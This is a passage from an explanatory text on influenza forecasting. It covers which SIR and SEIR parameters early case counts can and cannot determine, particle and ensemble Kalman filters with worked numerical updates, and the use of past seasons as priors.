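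Because of this trade-off, Moss and colleagues could treat everyone in Melbourne as susceptible, as in the $c = 0.5$ version of the example city. The trade-off is not quite exact in their system, though the error is negligible. Background cases come only from people who have not just become infectious, and that group shrinks slightly during the epidemic.

The drawback is that the fitted numbers can no longer be taken literally. The best observation probability in Melbourne was 5%, but this equals the chance that an infection is reported only if nobody was immune. If half the residents were susceptible, the same forecasts imply a probability of 10%, and if a third were, 15%. The fitted $R_0$ would need the same correction. Moss and colleagues accept this because they aimed to forecast the counts rather than to learn about the real population.

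Their argument requires the observation probability to adjust to the true level of immunity, but they held it constant across all nine years. The counts depend on the product $pNs$, which we call the reportable pool: the number of reports that would result if every susceptible person caught the infection. In all three versions of the example city, this pool is 10,000. In the Melbourne model it is always 5% of the population, so the model would not fit a season with unusually low immunity or unusually many visits to the doctor. Moss and colleagues suspect that their range of observation probabilities harmed the forecasts for 2007, when the peak was 50% higher than in any other year.

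Assuming a susceptible fraction also makes the observation probability identifiable in principle, but only later in the season. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* assumes that nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, and shows that the share of infections reported cannot be determined from early counts but can be once the susceptible group has shrunk noticeably. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumption about immunity.

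### Swapping the latent and infectious periods

The SEIR model has the same scaling, with the exposed fraction also divided by $c$, and it can have another ambiguity. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) showed in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that data on the number of people infectious at each moment determine the sum and the product of the latent rate $\sigma$ and the recovery rate $\gamma$, but not which rate is which. Given suitable starting numbers, an infection with a latent period of 3 days and an infectious period of 10 days can produce the same curve as one with the two periods swapped. Both rates are locally identifiable, because only a finite number of values fit, but not globally identifiable.

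To see how much this matters in practice, they generated 50 noise-free daily values using a latent rate of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate of 0.1. They then ran a standard fitting algorithm from a million starting guesses for the two rates. About 80% of the guesses led to the swapped solution, including many that were close to the true values.

The wrong solution would be easy to spot in this example because it makes the initial susceptible group 2.1 times as large as the whole population. But Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen warn that forbidding such values may not help, because the algorithm tends to stop at the edge of the permitted range instead of finding the right answer. They recommend rewriting the model in terms of the sum and the product, which removed the false solution. When they fitted all six unknown quantities, the rewritten model converged from just under 80% of starting guesses,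 while the original rarely converged.

Both solutions have the same effective reproduction number, which is 1.4 at the start. The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is 2 in the true solution and 0.67 in the swapped one. The effective number is identifiable even if an unknown share of infections goes unreported, which is a good reason for forecasters to report it rather than $R_0$.

Whether $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ can be swapped depends on the type of data. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, analysed a modified SEIR model observed through new cases and found that both rates were globally identifiable. Influenza surveillance mostly counts new cases, so a whole season of perfect data might distinguish the two rates. Data from early in the season would not, because the SEIR growth formula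 is unchanged when $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ are swapped.

### What the early counts contain

Write $s_0$ and $i_0$ for the susceptible and infectious fractions at the start. During the early exponential growth, the expected reports per day are

$$y(t) = \left(p N \beta s_0 i_0\right) e^{gt}, \qquad g = \beta s_0 - \gamma$$

On a logarithmic scale, early exponential growth is a straight line, defined by its starting level and slope. The early counts therefore provide only two numbers, however many counts there are, but the model has five unknowns: $p$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $s_0$ and $i_0$. Fixing the infectious period removes $\gamma$. The slope, which is the growth rate, then gives $\beta s_0$ and hence the effective reproduction number, and the starting level gives $p\,i_0$. Neither gives the size of the reportable pool, because the epidemic has hardly begun to deplete it.

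This uncertainty affects the forecast itself. The example city has an observation probability of 2% and 100 infectious people on day zero. In a second city, the probability is 8% and 25 people are infectious. The transmission rate is the same in both cities, and half the residents of each are susceptible. Counts in both grow at 0.10 per day from the same starting level, since 2% of 100 equals 8% of 25. But the reportable pool is 10,000 in the first city and 40,000 in the second.

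The 8% city has the same epidemic with a later start. Its infections have to quadruple to reach the level at which the 2% city began, which takes

$$\frac{\ln 4}{0.10} = 13.9 \text{ days}$$

so it peaks on about day 76 instead of day 62. Some 31,000 people catch the infection in the busiest week in either city, but 8% of that is about 2,500 reports, four times as many as 620. The expected weekly counts, rounded to the nearest five, are:

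| Week | 2% city | 8% city |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 |
| 5 | 145 | 155 |
| 6 | 255 | 305 |
| 7 | 405 | 575 |
| 8 | 555 | 1,015 |

After three weeks, the forecaster cannot tell the two cities apart from their counts. By week 6 the gap is 50 cases. If chance were the only source of scatter, a count of 255 would have a standard deviation of 16, and the forecaster could begin to tell the cities apart. With the noise setting that worked best in Melbourne, the standard deviation would be about 80. With that setting, the gap first exceeds one standard deviation in week 7, less than two weeks before the 2% city peaks. Even then, a forecaster who did not know the growth rate exactly could attribute some of the gap to a slightly faster or slower epidemic.

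### Why the size of the peak is harder to predict than its date

The two cities' reported peaks differ by a factor of four in height but by only two weeks in date. In general, if the assumed observation probability is wrong by a factor $f$, and the forecaster adjusts the initial infections to match the early counts, the height of the forecast peak is wrong by the same factor. Its date is wrong by only $\ln f / g$, because early growth is exponential. At a growth rate of $g = 0.10$ per day, an error of a factor of two doubles or halves the peak and moves it by a week.

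The peak's height is also sensitive to the growth rate. Dividing the SIR equation for $i$ by the one for $s$ gives

$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 s}$$

Integrating this from the start of the season to the peak, where $s = 1/R_0$, gives the share of the population infectious at the peak (leaving out the few people infectious at the start):

$$i_{\text{peak}} = s_0 \left(1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_e}{R_e}\right)$$

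With $R_e$ at 1.26, about 11,500 residents of the example city are infectious at the peak. If the growth rate is 10% lower, at 0.09 per day, $R_e$ is 1.234 and the peak is about 16% lower. If it is 10% higher, the peak is about 17% higher. The peak date moves by only four or five days out of 62. The peak height is more sensitive because, for $R_e$ near 1, the expression in brackets grows roughly with the square of $R_e - 1$, and the growth rate is proportional to $R_e - 1$.

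Early in the season, a 10% error in the estimated growth rate would be a good result. With 10, 20 and 40 cases reported in the first three weeks, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.023 per day, or 23%. An estimate within one standard error of the true rate can put the forecast peak anywhere from 35% too low to 40% too high. This calculation assumes the reportable pool is known and ignores background cases and any extra scatter, both of which would widen the range.

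The Melbourne results fit this pattern. In seasons with a clear peak, Moss and colleagues could predict the date of the peak to within ten days, four to six weeks ahead. They could predict its size to within a third in only some seasons, one to five weeks ahead.

### Tests on simulated epidemics

In a simulation, researchers know the true parameters, so they can check whether a fitting method recovers them. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in a population of ten million with no prior immunity and an $R_0$ of 3 in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*. They added noise 1,000 times and refitted the transmission rate $\beta$ and recovery rate $\gamma$ each time, using data up to about the peak on day 120. The estimates of $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. Yet the pairs of estimated rates fell almost exactly on a line along which the growth rate, $\beta -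 \gamma$, was constant.

The noise in that experiment was severe, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases every day, even early on when there were hardly any cases. A second calculation used milder noise, equal to 20% of the number infectious, and assumed that every infection was detected. After 60 days, halfway to the peak, a statistical test would still have had only a 50% chance of distinguishing the true infectious period of 14 days from one of about 40.

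Real data can produce even stranger estimates. Melikechi and colleagues fitted the SIR model to daily COVID-19 cases in New York City from February 29 to March 14, 2020, assuming that 5% of infections were reported. The best fit had a recovery rate of 4.22 per day, or an average infectious period of less than six hours. The transmission rate was 4.82 per day, 0.60 higher, which gives a doubling time of a little over a day. This difference describes how fast reported cases were rising while testing was expanding quickly, but the two rates are meaningless individually.

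Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, simulated 100 days of an SEIR epidemic in a population of a million, all susceptible apart from 100 exposed people. They then tried to recover the transmission, latent and recovery rates from the infectious counts in each half of that period separately, starting their fitting algorithm from 1,000 guesses that were typically about 50% off. With data from days 50 to 100, more than 95% of the attempts ended within 0.1% of the true values, but with data from days 0 to 50, the estimates were scattered widely.

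They repeated the test with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples parameter sets in proportion to their probability given the data, and the first half of the epidemic was again uninformative. Random variation in the epidemic made the estimates from the second half less precise but did not bias them. The agreement between such different methods suggests that a better algorithm would not solve the problem.

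Early data cannot separate the parameters because, before the peak, the numbers of exposed and infectious people grow in a nearly constant ratio. Sauer and colleagues derived the set of parameter values that give the same infectious curve under this approximation. These values form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of possible rates, and all give the same growth rate. A modeller has to know two of the three rates to find the third. $R_0$ varies widely across the surface, so the early counts barely constrain it. Even when Sauer and colleagues supplied the correct recovery rate, the other two rates became well determined only as the data approached the peak, between days 60 and 80.

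*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) measures how quickly a forecaster can learn eight quantities, including the three SIR parameters (transmission rate, recovery rate and susceptible fraction), $R_0$, the growth rate, and the timing and height of the peak. The forecaster starts with broad uniform priors on the three parameters and receives one noisy count of infectious people per day. For each quantity, the paper calculates how much more probable the data make the true value, on average.

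The growth rate was the first quantity that could be learned from the data. In a preprint of the study, Case and colleagues reported that five days of data made its true value more than 25 times as probable as before. By the time the outbreak peaked, the true timing and height of the peak were also more than 20 times as probable as at the start. The transmission rate was the hardest quantity to learn, and $R_0$ and the final size of the outbreak were nearly as hard to learn as the individual parameters.

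Case and colleagues explain this in three phases. While infections grow exponentially, the forecaster can quickly rule out parameter sets with the wrong growth rate. As growth slows, sets that match the height and date of the peak become more plausible, but the transmission rate is still poorly determined. After the peak, the rate of decline increasingly depends on recovery alone, so the forecaster can then estimate the recovery rate and rule out many of the remaining sets.

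Case and colleagues found that testing more often before the peak, which raised the number of counts from 10 to 40, revealed little more about the parameters. The same increase helped considerably when the counts extended past the peak. For a surveillance system, daily reporting in the first month is therefore a poor substitute for data from later in the season.

The main example in Case and colleagues' paper is more favourable for learning the parameters than an influenza season. The effective reproduction number starts at 3.75, so the outbreak peaks in about nine days, and the forecaster knows both the initial number of infections and the testing rate. Knowing the testing rate removes the ambiguity between the 2% city and the 8% city, which probably explains much of the success in learning the height of the peak. When Case and colleagues varied the true parameters, milder outbreaks were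 generally harder to learn from. The susceptible fraction was the hardest parameter to learn. For a quarter of the parameter combinations, data up to the day after the peak made its true value slightly less probable than it was under the prior.

### Profile likelihood

A forecaster can check a particular model and dataset for these problems with a profile likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given set of parameters. To profile the observation probability, the forecaster fixes it at 1%, fits all the other parameters and records the likelihood. The forecaster repeats this at 2%, 3% and so on, then plots the results.

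A sharp peak in the plot means the data determine the parameter well. A 95% confidence interval usually includes all values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If the curve never falls that far on one side, the interval has no limit there, and the parameter is not practically identifiable under the definition Chen and colleagues cite.

After three weeks in the example city, the profile would be almost flat. At 1% the best fit has 200 people infectious on day zero, at 2% it has 100, and at 8% it has 25, and all three match the counts equally well. If the susceptible fraction is free to vary, the profile stays flat even with perfect data from the whole season, because of the exact trade-off. If the forecaster fixes the susceptible fraction, a peak gradually forms as the epidemic slows. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) attributes the method's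 popularity partly to this ability to detect both structural and practical problems.

The flatness comes from refitting the other parameters each time the observation probability changes. A forecaster who changed only the observation probability would see the fit get much worse, and might wrongly conclude that the data had determined that probability.

### Unidentified parameters and usable forecasts

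A model can forecast well even if its parameters are poorly determined. *Threshold Geometry, Bifurcation, and Data-Driven Analysis of a Vaccination-Treatment Model* (2026) fitted a hepatitis B model and found through a profile analysis that the data constrained the model's outputs strongly but several of its parameters only weakly. This was because the other parameters could compensate when one changed.

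Sauer and colleagues took a wrong parameter set with the correct growth rate, altered it by about 10% in two ways, and simulated 30 epidemics each way. When they altered all three rates at random, the epidemics varied greatly. When they adjusted the transmission rate to preserve the growth rate, the epidemics stayed much closer to the true one, even though their parameters were wrong. In their informal experience, this works when the parameters are within about 20% of their true values.

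Those simulations assumed that everyone was susceptible and the forecaster saw every infection, so the reportable pool was known. Sauer and colleagues also remark that a modeller can still forecast future cases despite under-reporting, provided that a constant share goes unreported. This holds only if the modeller also adjusts the susceptible group. In the 2% city, a model that treats reported cases as all infections needs 10,000 susceptible people. With 500,000, the model will match the early counts just as well, but forecast a peak 50 times too high and 39 days too late.

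Which parameters matter therefore depends on what the user needs to forecast. Forecasting next week's reported count requires little more than the growth rate and the current level. The reported peak also depends on the size of the reportable pool, but not on how many people are susceptible and how likely each infection is to be observed, taken separately. The number of infections does depend on these separate values, which case data alone cannot determine.

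Forecasting the effect of an intervention is even harder. Case and colleagues point out that parameter sets with similar early curves can respond differently when a health authority changes one part of the process. For example, growth of 0.10 per day is compatible with an infectious period of 2.6 days and an $R_e$ of 1.26, or with a period of 4 days and an $R_e$ of 1.40. Suppose a treatment ends everyone's infectiousness one day sooner. If the period was 2.6 days, it shortens to 1.6 days, $R_e$ falls to 0.78, and the epidemic dies out. If it was 4 days, it shortens to 3 days, $R_e$ falls only to 1.05, and cases continue to rise.

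## How the estimates are updated each week

The French, Melbourne and Columbia systems keep hundreds or thousands of simulated epidemics, because many different parameter sets fit the early counts and keeping only the best one would ignore most of the uncertainty. They revise the whole collection when a new count arrives. A particle filter discards the simulations that predicted the count badly, while an ensemble Kalman filter keeps them all and moves each one towards the count.

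### The particle filter

A particle is one simulated epidemic, with its own parameter values and its own numbers of susceptible and infectious people. Andronico and colleagues used 10,000 particles. The standard version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw each particle's parameters and starting numbers at random from the prior, and give all particles equal weight.
2. Run each particle forward one week and record the count it predicts.
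3. When the real count arrives, calculate how probable it would be if the particle were correct. Multiply the particle's weight by this probability, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Resample, which means drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights. Particles with high weights are likely to appear several times, and those with low weights tend to disappear.
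5. Add a little random noise, so that copies of the same particle differ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to the latest count, then run the remaining particles forward to the end of the season. Their spread is the forecast.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule one week at a time. In the last step there are no more counts to compare the particles with, so the standard filter stops weighting them. Andronico and colleagues also tested a version that continues to weight them by their resemblance to past seasons.

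### One update, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Three weeks into a season in the example city, a forecaster has four particles with equal weights. All four have an infectious period of 2.6 days, half the population susceptible at the start, and about 40 expected reports in week 3. They differ in their initial effective reproduction number and their observation probability. The count for week 4 is 120, higher than all four predictions.

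| Particle | $R_e$ | Observation probability | Predicted count | Probability of a count of 120 | New weight | Forecast peak weekly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 | 2% | 60 | 0.07% | 4% | 270 |
| B | 1.26 | 2% | 75 | 0.31% | 19% | 620 |
| C | 1.26 | 8% | 80 | 0.43% | 26% | 2,500 |
| D | 1.36 | 2% | 100 | 0.85% | 51% | 1,050 |

The probabilities come from a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter $k$ of 10, the value that worked best in Melbourne. For a count $y$ and a prediction $\mu$, the probability is proportional to

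$$\frac{\mu^{y}}{(\mu + k)^{\,y+k}}$$

All four probabilities are small because any exact count is improbable, but only their ratios affect the new weights. Dividing each probability by their total, 1.66%, gives these weights. For particle D, the weight is 0.85/1.66, or 51%.

The weighted average of $R_e$ rises from 1.26 to 1.31, while the average observation probability stays at 3.5%. Particles B and C predicted almost the same count, so their weights remain similar even though C's peak is four times as high as B's. The new count improves the estimate of growth but provides almost no information about the observation probability.

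With these weights, four random draws would most likely include D about twice, B and C about once each, and A not at all. Suppose this happens and the added noise changes $R_e$ in the two copies of D to 1.35 and 1.38. The forecaster then runs the four particles forward and gets peaks ranging from about 620 to 2,500 reports a week. A real system does the same with thousands of particles and calculates its prediction intervals from the distribution of their forecasts.

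### How much mismatch to tolerate

The dispersion parameter determines how strongly a single count changes the weights. Repeating the update with two other values of $k$ from the Melbourne tests gives:

| $k$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Effective number of particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 25% | 26% | 28% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4% | 19% | 26% | 51% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.0 |

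The last column shows how many equally weighted particles would be about as informative as the weighted set. For weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

When $k$ is 1,000, one surprising count leaves particle D with almost all the weight, a problem called particle degeneracy. The forecast looks very precise, but only because the other possibilities have been lost. If D is wrong, the filter has no alternatives left, and the small amount of noise added each week may be too little to reach better values.

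When $k$ is 1, the standard deviation of each predicted count is about as large as the count itself, so a particle loses little weight even when its prediction is bad. The filter therefore keeps nearly all the particles each week, and the prediction intervals stay wide.

Moss and colleagues had both problems in Melbourne. At $k = 1{,}000$, degeneracy occurred in at least four of the nine years. Forecasts of the peak's timing were about as good at $k = 100$ as at $k = 10$, but degeneracy was more frequent at $k = 100$. It still occurred at $k = 10$ in 2008 and 2014.

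They could not find a setting that worked in every year. They tried a different noise distribution, five times as many particles and less frequent resampling, but these changes prevented degeneracy in the difficult seasons and made forecasts worse in the others. If degeneracy appears during a live season, they recommend discarding the forecast, adjusting the model and restarting the filter. If a single count causes the degeneracy, they suggest lowering $k$ and recalculating the weights.

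The amount of noise in step 5 is a similar compromise. Resampling without noise leaves more and more copies of fewer and fewer particles, but too much noise moves the particles away from values that the earlier counts supported. Andronico and colleagues chose the amount by testing it on past seasons, and found that adding noise to $R_0$ substantially improved their particle filters.

### Ensemble Kalman filters

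An ensemble Kalman filter also runs many simulations, called ensemble members, but it never weights or discards them. It first calculates how far each member should move towards the new count:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + K\,(y - x_{\text{old}}), \qquad K = \frac{\text{variance of the predictions}}{\text{variance of the predictions} + \text{variance of the observation}}$$

Here $x$ is the member's predicted count and $K$ is the Kalman gain. $K$ ranges from near 0, when the members' predictions are close together and the data are noisy, to near 1, when the predictions vary widely and the data are reliable. The closer $K$ is to 1, the further each member moves toward the observed count.

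In the same invented example, the four predictions have a variance of 273. The observation variance is 719 if the forecaster averages the four negative binomial variances, as Temfack and Wyse (2025) do in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*. The gain is 273/(273 + 719), or 0.275, so each prediction moves 27.5% of the way to 120. Particle A goes from 60 to about 77, and D from 100 to about 106.

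The filter then adjusts the unobserved quantities according to how they vary with the predicted count across the ensemble. Here, $R_e$ is about 0.05 higher for every 10 additional predicted cases. Since A's prediction rose by 16.5 cases, its $R_e$ rises by 0.08, to 1.24. The average $R_e$ rises from 1.26 to 1.32, almost the same as in the particle filter. The average observation probability rises only from 3.5% to 3.6%, because it hardly varies with the predicted count.

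This calculation leaves out the separate random noise that the standard ensemble Kalman filter adds to the count for each member. Without that noise, the update would make the ensemble too narrow. The ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, which the Columbia group has often used, adds no noise and instead calculates how far to move each member so that the ensemble has the correct variance.

Because the method keeps every member, a few hundred are usually enough. But it assumes bell-shaped distributions and straight-line relationships between the count and every other estimated quantity. Neither assumption is quite true of an epidemic, in which a small change in $R_e$ can have a large effect on the peak.

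Ensemble filters have a problem similar to degeneracy, called filter divergence. Each update brings the ensemble members closer together. If they get too close, the gain falls towards zero and new counts have little effect on the estimates. The usual fix is inflation, which multiplies the ensemble's variance by a number slightly above 1 before each update.

The exact settings seem to matter less in an ensemble filter than in a particle filter. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* tested inflation factors from 1.00 to 1.03 on data from Arizona and Indiana, and divided the observation variance by 10 and by 100. Neither setting was critical to accuracy, but the factor that converts reported cases into infections was. Andronico and colleagues also found that inflation had little effect in France. The settings probably matter less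 because an ensemble filter adjusts a poor simulation instead of deleting it, so one bad update does less lasting damage.

### Refitting the whole season

A forecaster can refit the model to the whole season so far using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), instead of updating last week's estimates. The algorithm starts with one parameter set and repeatedly proposes a change. It accepts changes that make the set more probable given the data, and sometimes accepts changes that make it less probable. After many thousands of steps, the sets it has visited form a sample from the range of plausible values. The forecaster runs the algorithm again when the next count arrives.

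Birrell, Wernsich and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient real-time monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic*, needed 700,000 iterations and almost four hours to fit 245 days of pandemic data with MCMC. MCMC becomes slower and explores the possible values less efficiently as data accumulate, according to *Real time analysis of epidemic data* (2019). Birrell and colleagues' sequential alternative, a relative of the particle filter, generally got faster as the epidemic went on, though they ran it on 255 processors and MCMC on eight.

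The distinction between updating and refitting is not always clear. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) points out that some algorithms described as sequential go back over all the earlier data. Birrell and colleagues' method does so whenever it replaces duplicate particles, because it tests each proposed replacement against the full history.

Whether parameters can change during the season matters more for interpreting a forecast. An ordinary MCMC fit uses one set of constant parameters for every week. Many filters let parameters change at each update, so the infectious period in week 10 can differ from the one in week 3. Birrell and colleagues kept parameters constant in their sequential method and judged it by how closely it reproduced the MCMC results.

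In a simulated pandemic, a public health intervention suddenly changed how cases were reported on day 83. With data on confirmed cases, the basic algorithm did not agree well with MCMC again until about day 100, and with noisier data on doctor visits, it never did. Introducing each surprising batch of data gradually largely solved the problem, because the particles could move towards the new values in several small steps.

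Hybrid methods can combine constant parameters with fast updating. Temfack and Wyse ran a separate ensemble Kalman filter for each of 1,000 parameter sets. In three simulated epidemics, this was five to seven times faster than running a particle filter for each set, and most of the estimates were similar.

### Six filters on 115 US cities

In *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza*, Yang, Karspeck and Shaman (2014) ran six methods with the same SIRS model and data from seven seasons between 2003–04 and 2011–12. They first measured how closely each method could reproduce a season that had already ended. The errors below are averages over all cities and seasons, in influenza cases per 100,000 patient visits.

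| Method | How it estimates the parameters | Fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adjustment Kalman filter | Moves them every week | 113 |
| Rank histogram filter (an ensemble filter without the bell-curve assumption) | Moves them every week | 118 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | Moves them every week | 126 |
| Basic particle filter | Reweights and resamples them every week | 155 |
| Particle MCMC | Finds one constant set for all the data | 245 |
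| Iterated filtering | Passes through all the data repeatedly until the estimates settle | 254 |

The four methods that could change parameters during the season fitted much better, especially when there was more than one peak. In 2010–11, cities in Arizona had an H3N2 outbreak followed by an H1N1 outbreak. Particle MCMC and iterated filtering produced a single peak between the two outbreaks. The model had no second strain, so it could produce a second peak only if its parameters changed mid-season.

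Flexibility helped the filters reproduce past counts more than it helped them predict future ones. When a method predicted that the peak was one to four weeks away, the three particle-based methods (the basic filter, particle MCMC and iterated filtering) were right to within a week 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the three ensemble filters. When a method indicated that the peak had passed two to six weeks earlier, the ensemble filters were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the particle-based methods. The differences are modest, and Yang, Karspeck and Shaman describe the six methods as comparable overall.

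### Re-probing

Both kinds of filter can become unable to fit new data. For example, after ten weeks of a mild H3N2 outbreak, all the remaining simulations may have few susceptible people left. If H1N1 then takes over and many more people are susceptible to it, no simulation can reproduce the new rise in cases.

Yang and Shaman (2014), in *A simple modification for improving inference of non-linear dynamical systems*, proposed a remedy called space re-probing. After each weekly update, they reset the number of susceptible people in a random 2% of the simulations to between 50% and 60% of the population. In most weeks, the reset simulations predict the next count badly, and a particle filter soon drops them. If the epidemic has changed abruptly, these simulations may be the only ones that fit, and the filter can quickly multiply them.

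Adding re-probing to the same six methods reduced the fitting error in 75% to 95% of runs, depending on the method, in tests on nine seasons. The gains in forecasting were smaller and less consistent. For the basic particle filter, the accuracy of peak timing improved by seven percentage points in 2012–13. In the other seasons it rose by at most two points, and in some it fell slightly. With re-probing, particle filters also needed only 3,000 particles instead of 10,000, which roughly halved the computing time. All of these tests were retrospective.

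### Why an estimate moves

Sometimes an estimate changes because the forecaster has more information. In the worked update, the average $R_e$ rose to 1.31 because the count made slow growth less plausible, although nothing about the virus had to change in week 4. These changes should get smaller as data accumulate, and the intervals should narrow.

The epidemic itself may also have changed. If schools close, people have fewer contacts, and the transmission rate really is lower than it was a week earlier. An estimate that stayed put would be wrong. (The effective reproduction number also falls as people become immune, but the model already accounts for this.)

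The third possibility is that the filter is absorbing an error in the model. Suppose that news reports about influenza send more people to their doctors in week 4, and the observation probability in the example city doubles from 2% to 4%. The expected count is then 150 instead of 75. A filter that holds the probability at 2% can explain a rise from 40 to 150 only by faster growth:

$$g = \frac{\ln(150/40)}{7} = 0.19 \text{ per day}, \qquad R_e = 1 + 0.19 \times 2.6 = 1.49$$

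Reported counts can start rising faster even when infections are growing no faster than before. A forecaster who sees only the counts cannot tell this apart from a real increase in transmission, at least in the first week.

The count in week 5 helps distinguish a change in reporting from a rise in transmission. If people keep seeing their doctors at the new rate, the count will be about 290, a little less than double the previous week's, which is the same growth as without the change. If transmission had risen, the count would nearly quadruple again. In the first case, a flexible filter will bring $R_e$ back down, but it will still forecast a peak of around 620 reports a week, about half the real figure, because the model's reportable pool is 10,000 and the true one is now about 20,000.

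Filters also provide a routine check on the model. Before using a new count, the forecaster has a predicted distribution for it. Birrell and colleagues recommend formally comparing each count with its predicted distribution. An occasional count in the tail is normal, but a long run of them suggests that the model is wrong and that the parameters are shifting to compensate.

### Good tracking with wrong parameters

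A filter's curve passes close to the observed counts partly because the filter has just used those counts to correct it, so a close fit is weak evidence that the parameters are right. Yang, Karspeck and Shaman found that the filters overestimated the infectious period in some difficult outbreaks, but short-term predictions did not seem less accurate as a result. In Yang and Shaman's tests, the unmodified ensemble adjustment filter sometimes estimated an infectious period above 10 days, several times longer than the volunteer studies suggest. Such estimates were less common with re-probing, which gave the filter a more realistic way to account for a second wave.

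Short-term forecasts can be accurate despite such errors because the filter corrects the current level and growth rate every week, but forecasts of the whole season cannot. For example, at a growth rate of 0.10 per day, assuming an infectious period of 10 days instead of 2.6 raises the predicted share of initially susceptible people who become infected from 38% to 80%.

Temfack and Wyse saw a milder form of this in their simulations, where they knew the true values. Their filters followed the daily cases closely, but the intervals for the effective reproduction number stayed much wider, particularly early on. They think the wide intervals accurately reflect how little information the case counts provide.

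Small errors in the estimates also grow as the forecast extends beyond the data. Pei and Shaman (2017) found in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* that this growth follows a consistent pattern in their compartmental model. Correcting for it improved retrospective forecasts for 95 US cities at lead times of up to ten weeks.

Weekly corrections can make the model's faults hard to find. In *Forecasting the 2013–2014 Influenza Season using Wikipedia*, Hickmann, Fairchild and colleagues (2014) point out that if a filter adjusts the number of people in each group, the groups may no longer add up to the whole population, and the resulting curve may not match any single run of the model. They therefore adjusted only the parameters and starting conditions, using the three latest observations, and reran the model from the start of the season each time. This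 kept the model's faults visible. Their forecasts did well before the peak but poorly in the tail of the season, which they attributed to the model's lack of reinfection and multiple strains.

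## Using past seasons and immunity data to narrow early forecasts

Forecasters can estimate an epidemic's growth rate and current level from early counts, but these counts provide very little information about the size of the reportable pool or the peak that depends on it. Forecasters can supplement them with records of earlier epidemics, blood tests for immunity or weather data. Each of these sources requires an assumption that the current season's counts cannot yet confirm, most often that the new season will resemble earlier ones.

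### Priors built from past epidemics

A prior that looks narrow can still allow epidemics of very different sizes. In *Model selection for seasonal influenza forecasting*, Zarebski, Dawson and colleagues (2017) started their Melbourne simulations with everyone susceptible and a uniform prior on $R_0$ between 1 and 1.5. In an SIR model with those settings, 0.4% of the population is infectious at the peak if $R_0$ is 1.1, and 6.3% if it is 1.5, which is nearly 15 times as many. Few cities have seen peaks vary that much.

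In 2017 the Melbourne group put the prior on the epidemics instead of the parameters. Moss, Zarebski and colleagues, in *Anatomy of a seasonal influenza epidemic forecast*, describe the method, which they used for Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane, the Gold Coast and Toowoomba:

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the peak weeks and peak sizes of previous seasons.
2. Draw a set of SEIR parameters from the old, broad priors.
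3. Simulate the epidemic that these parameters produce.
4. Accept the parameter set with a probability proportional to the density of its peak week and size under the distribution from step 1.

The accepted sets become the particles used at the start of the season. Step 4 depends only on the simulated peak, so the forecaster does not need to know which combination of parameters produced past peaks. That combination could not be determined from case counts.

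The four particles from the worked update in the previous section show what the method does. They forecast peaks of 270, 620, 2,500 and 1,050 reports a week. Suppose that past peaks in the example city averaged 700 reports with a standard deviation of 250, and leave the peak week aside. Relative to a simulation with an exactly average peak, the chance of accepting each particle is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{peak} - 700)^2}{2 \times 250^2}\right)$$

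This is 23% for particle A, 95% for B and 38% for D, but less than one in a hundred billion for C. B and C differ only in their observation probabilities, 2% and 8%, yet the prior rules out C before the season starts. If 8% of infections are reported that year, the filter has lost the only correct simulation.

In the Australian system, all the simulations for a city used the same observation probability, chosen from earlier seasons, so there were no simulations with other values to reject.

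In 2016, with the broad priors, early forecasts of the peak date were vague and inaccurate in every city, and they narrowed only five to eight weeks before the peak. The new priors made the 2017 forecasts much narrower from the start. These forecasts were also accurate, because the epidemics peaked at about the usual time. A list of past peak dates would probably have predicted the peak nearly as well at that stage. The 2017 system also included humidity for the first time, so comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of the priors. Later in the 2017 season, the counts rose above the range the priors allowed, and the forecasts failed until the team corrected the observation probability.

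Moss and colleagues suggest refining the prior once laboratories have identified the season's main subtype by using only past epidemics of that subtype. This would make the prior more relevant but leave fewer seasons to build it from.

### Weighting the projection by past seasons

The Australian method uses historical data once, before the first count arrives. The French modified particle filter also uses it after the latest count, when a standard filter would stop weighting particles. Andronico and colleagues continued to weight and resample the particles every week to the end of the season, replacing the missing observations with the usual incidence for each calendar week.

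They tried two weighting schemes. Let $z_k$ be the incidence that a particle forecasts for calendar week $k$, and let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the lowest and highest incidence in that week across the training seasons. The first scheme gives full weight to anything inside the historical range:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha (P_k - z_k)} & \text{if } z_k < P_k \\ 1 & \text{if } P_k \le z_k \le Q_k \\ e^{-\alpha (z_k - Q_k)} & \text{if } z_k > Q_k \end{cases}$$

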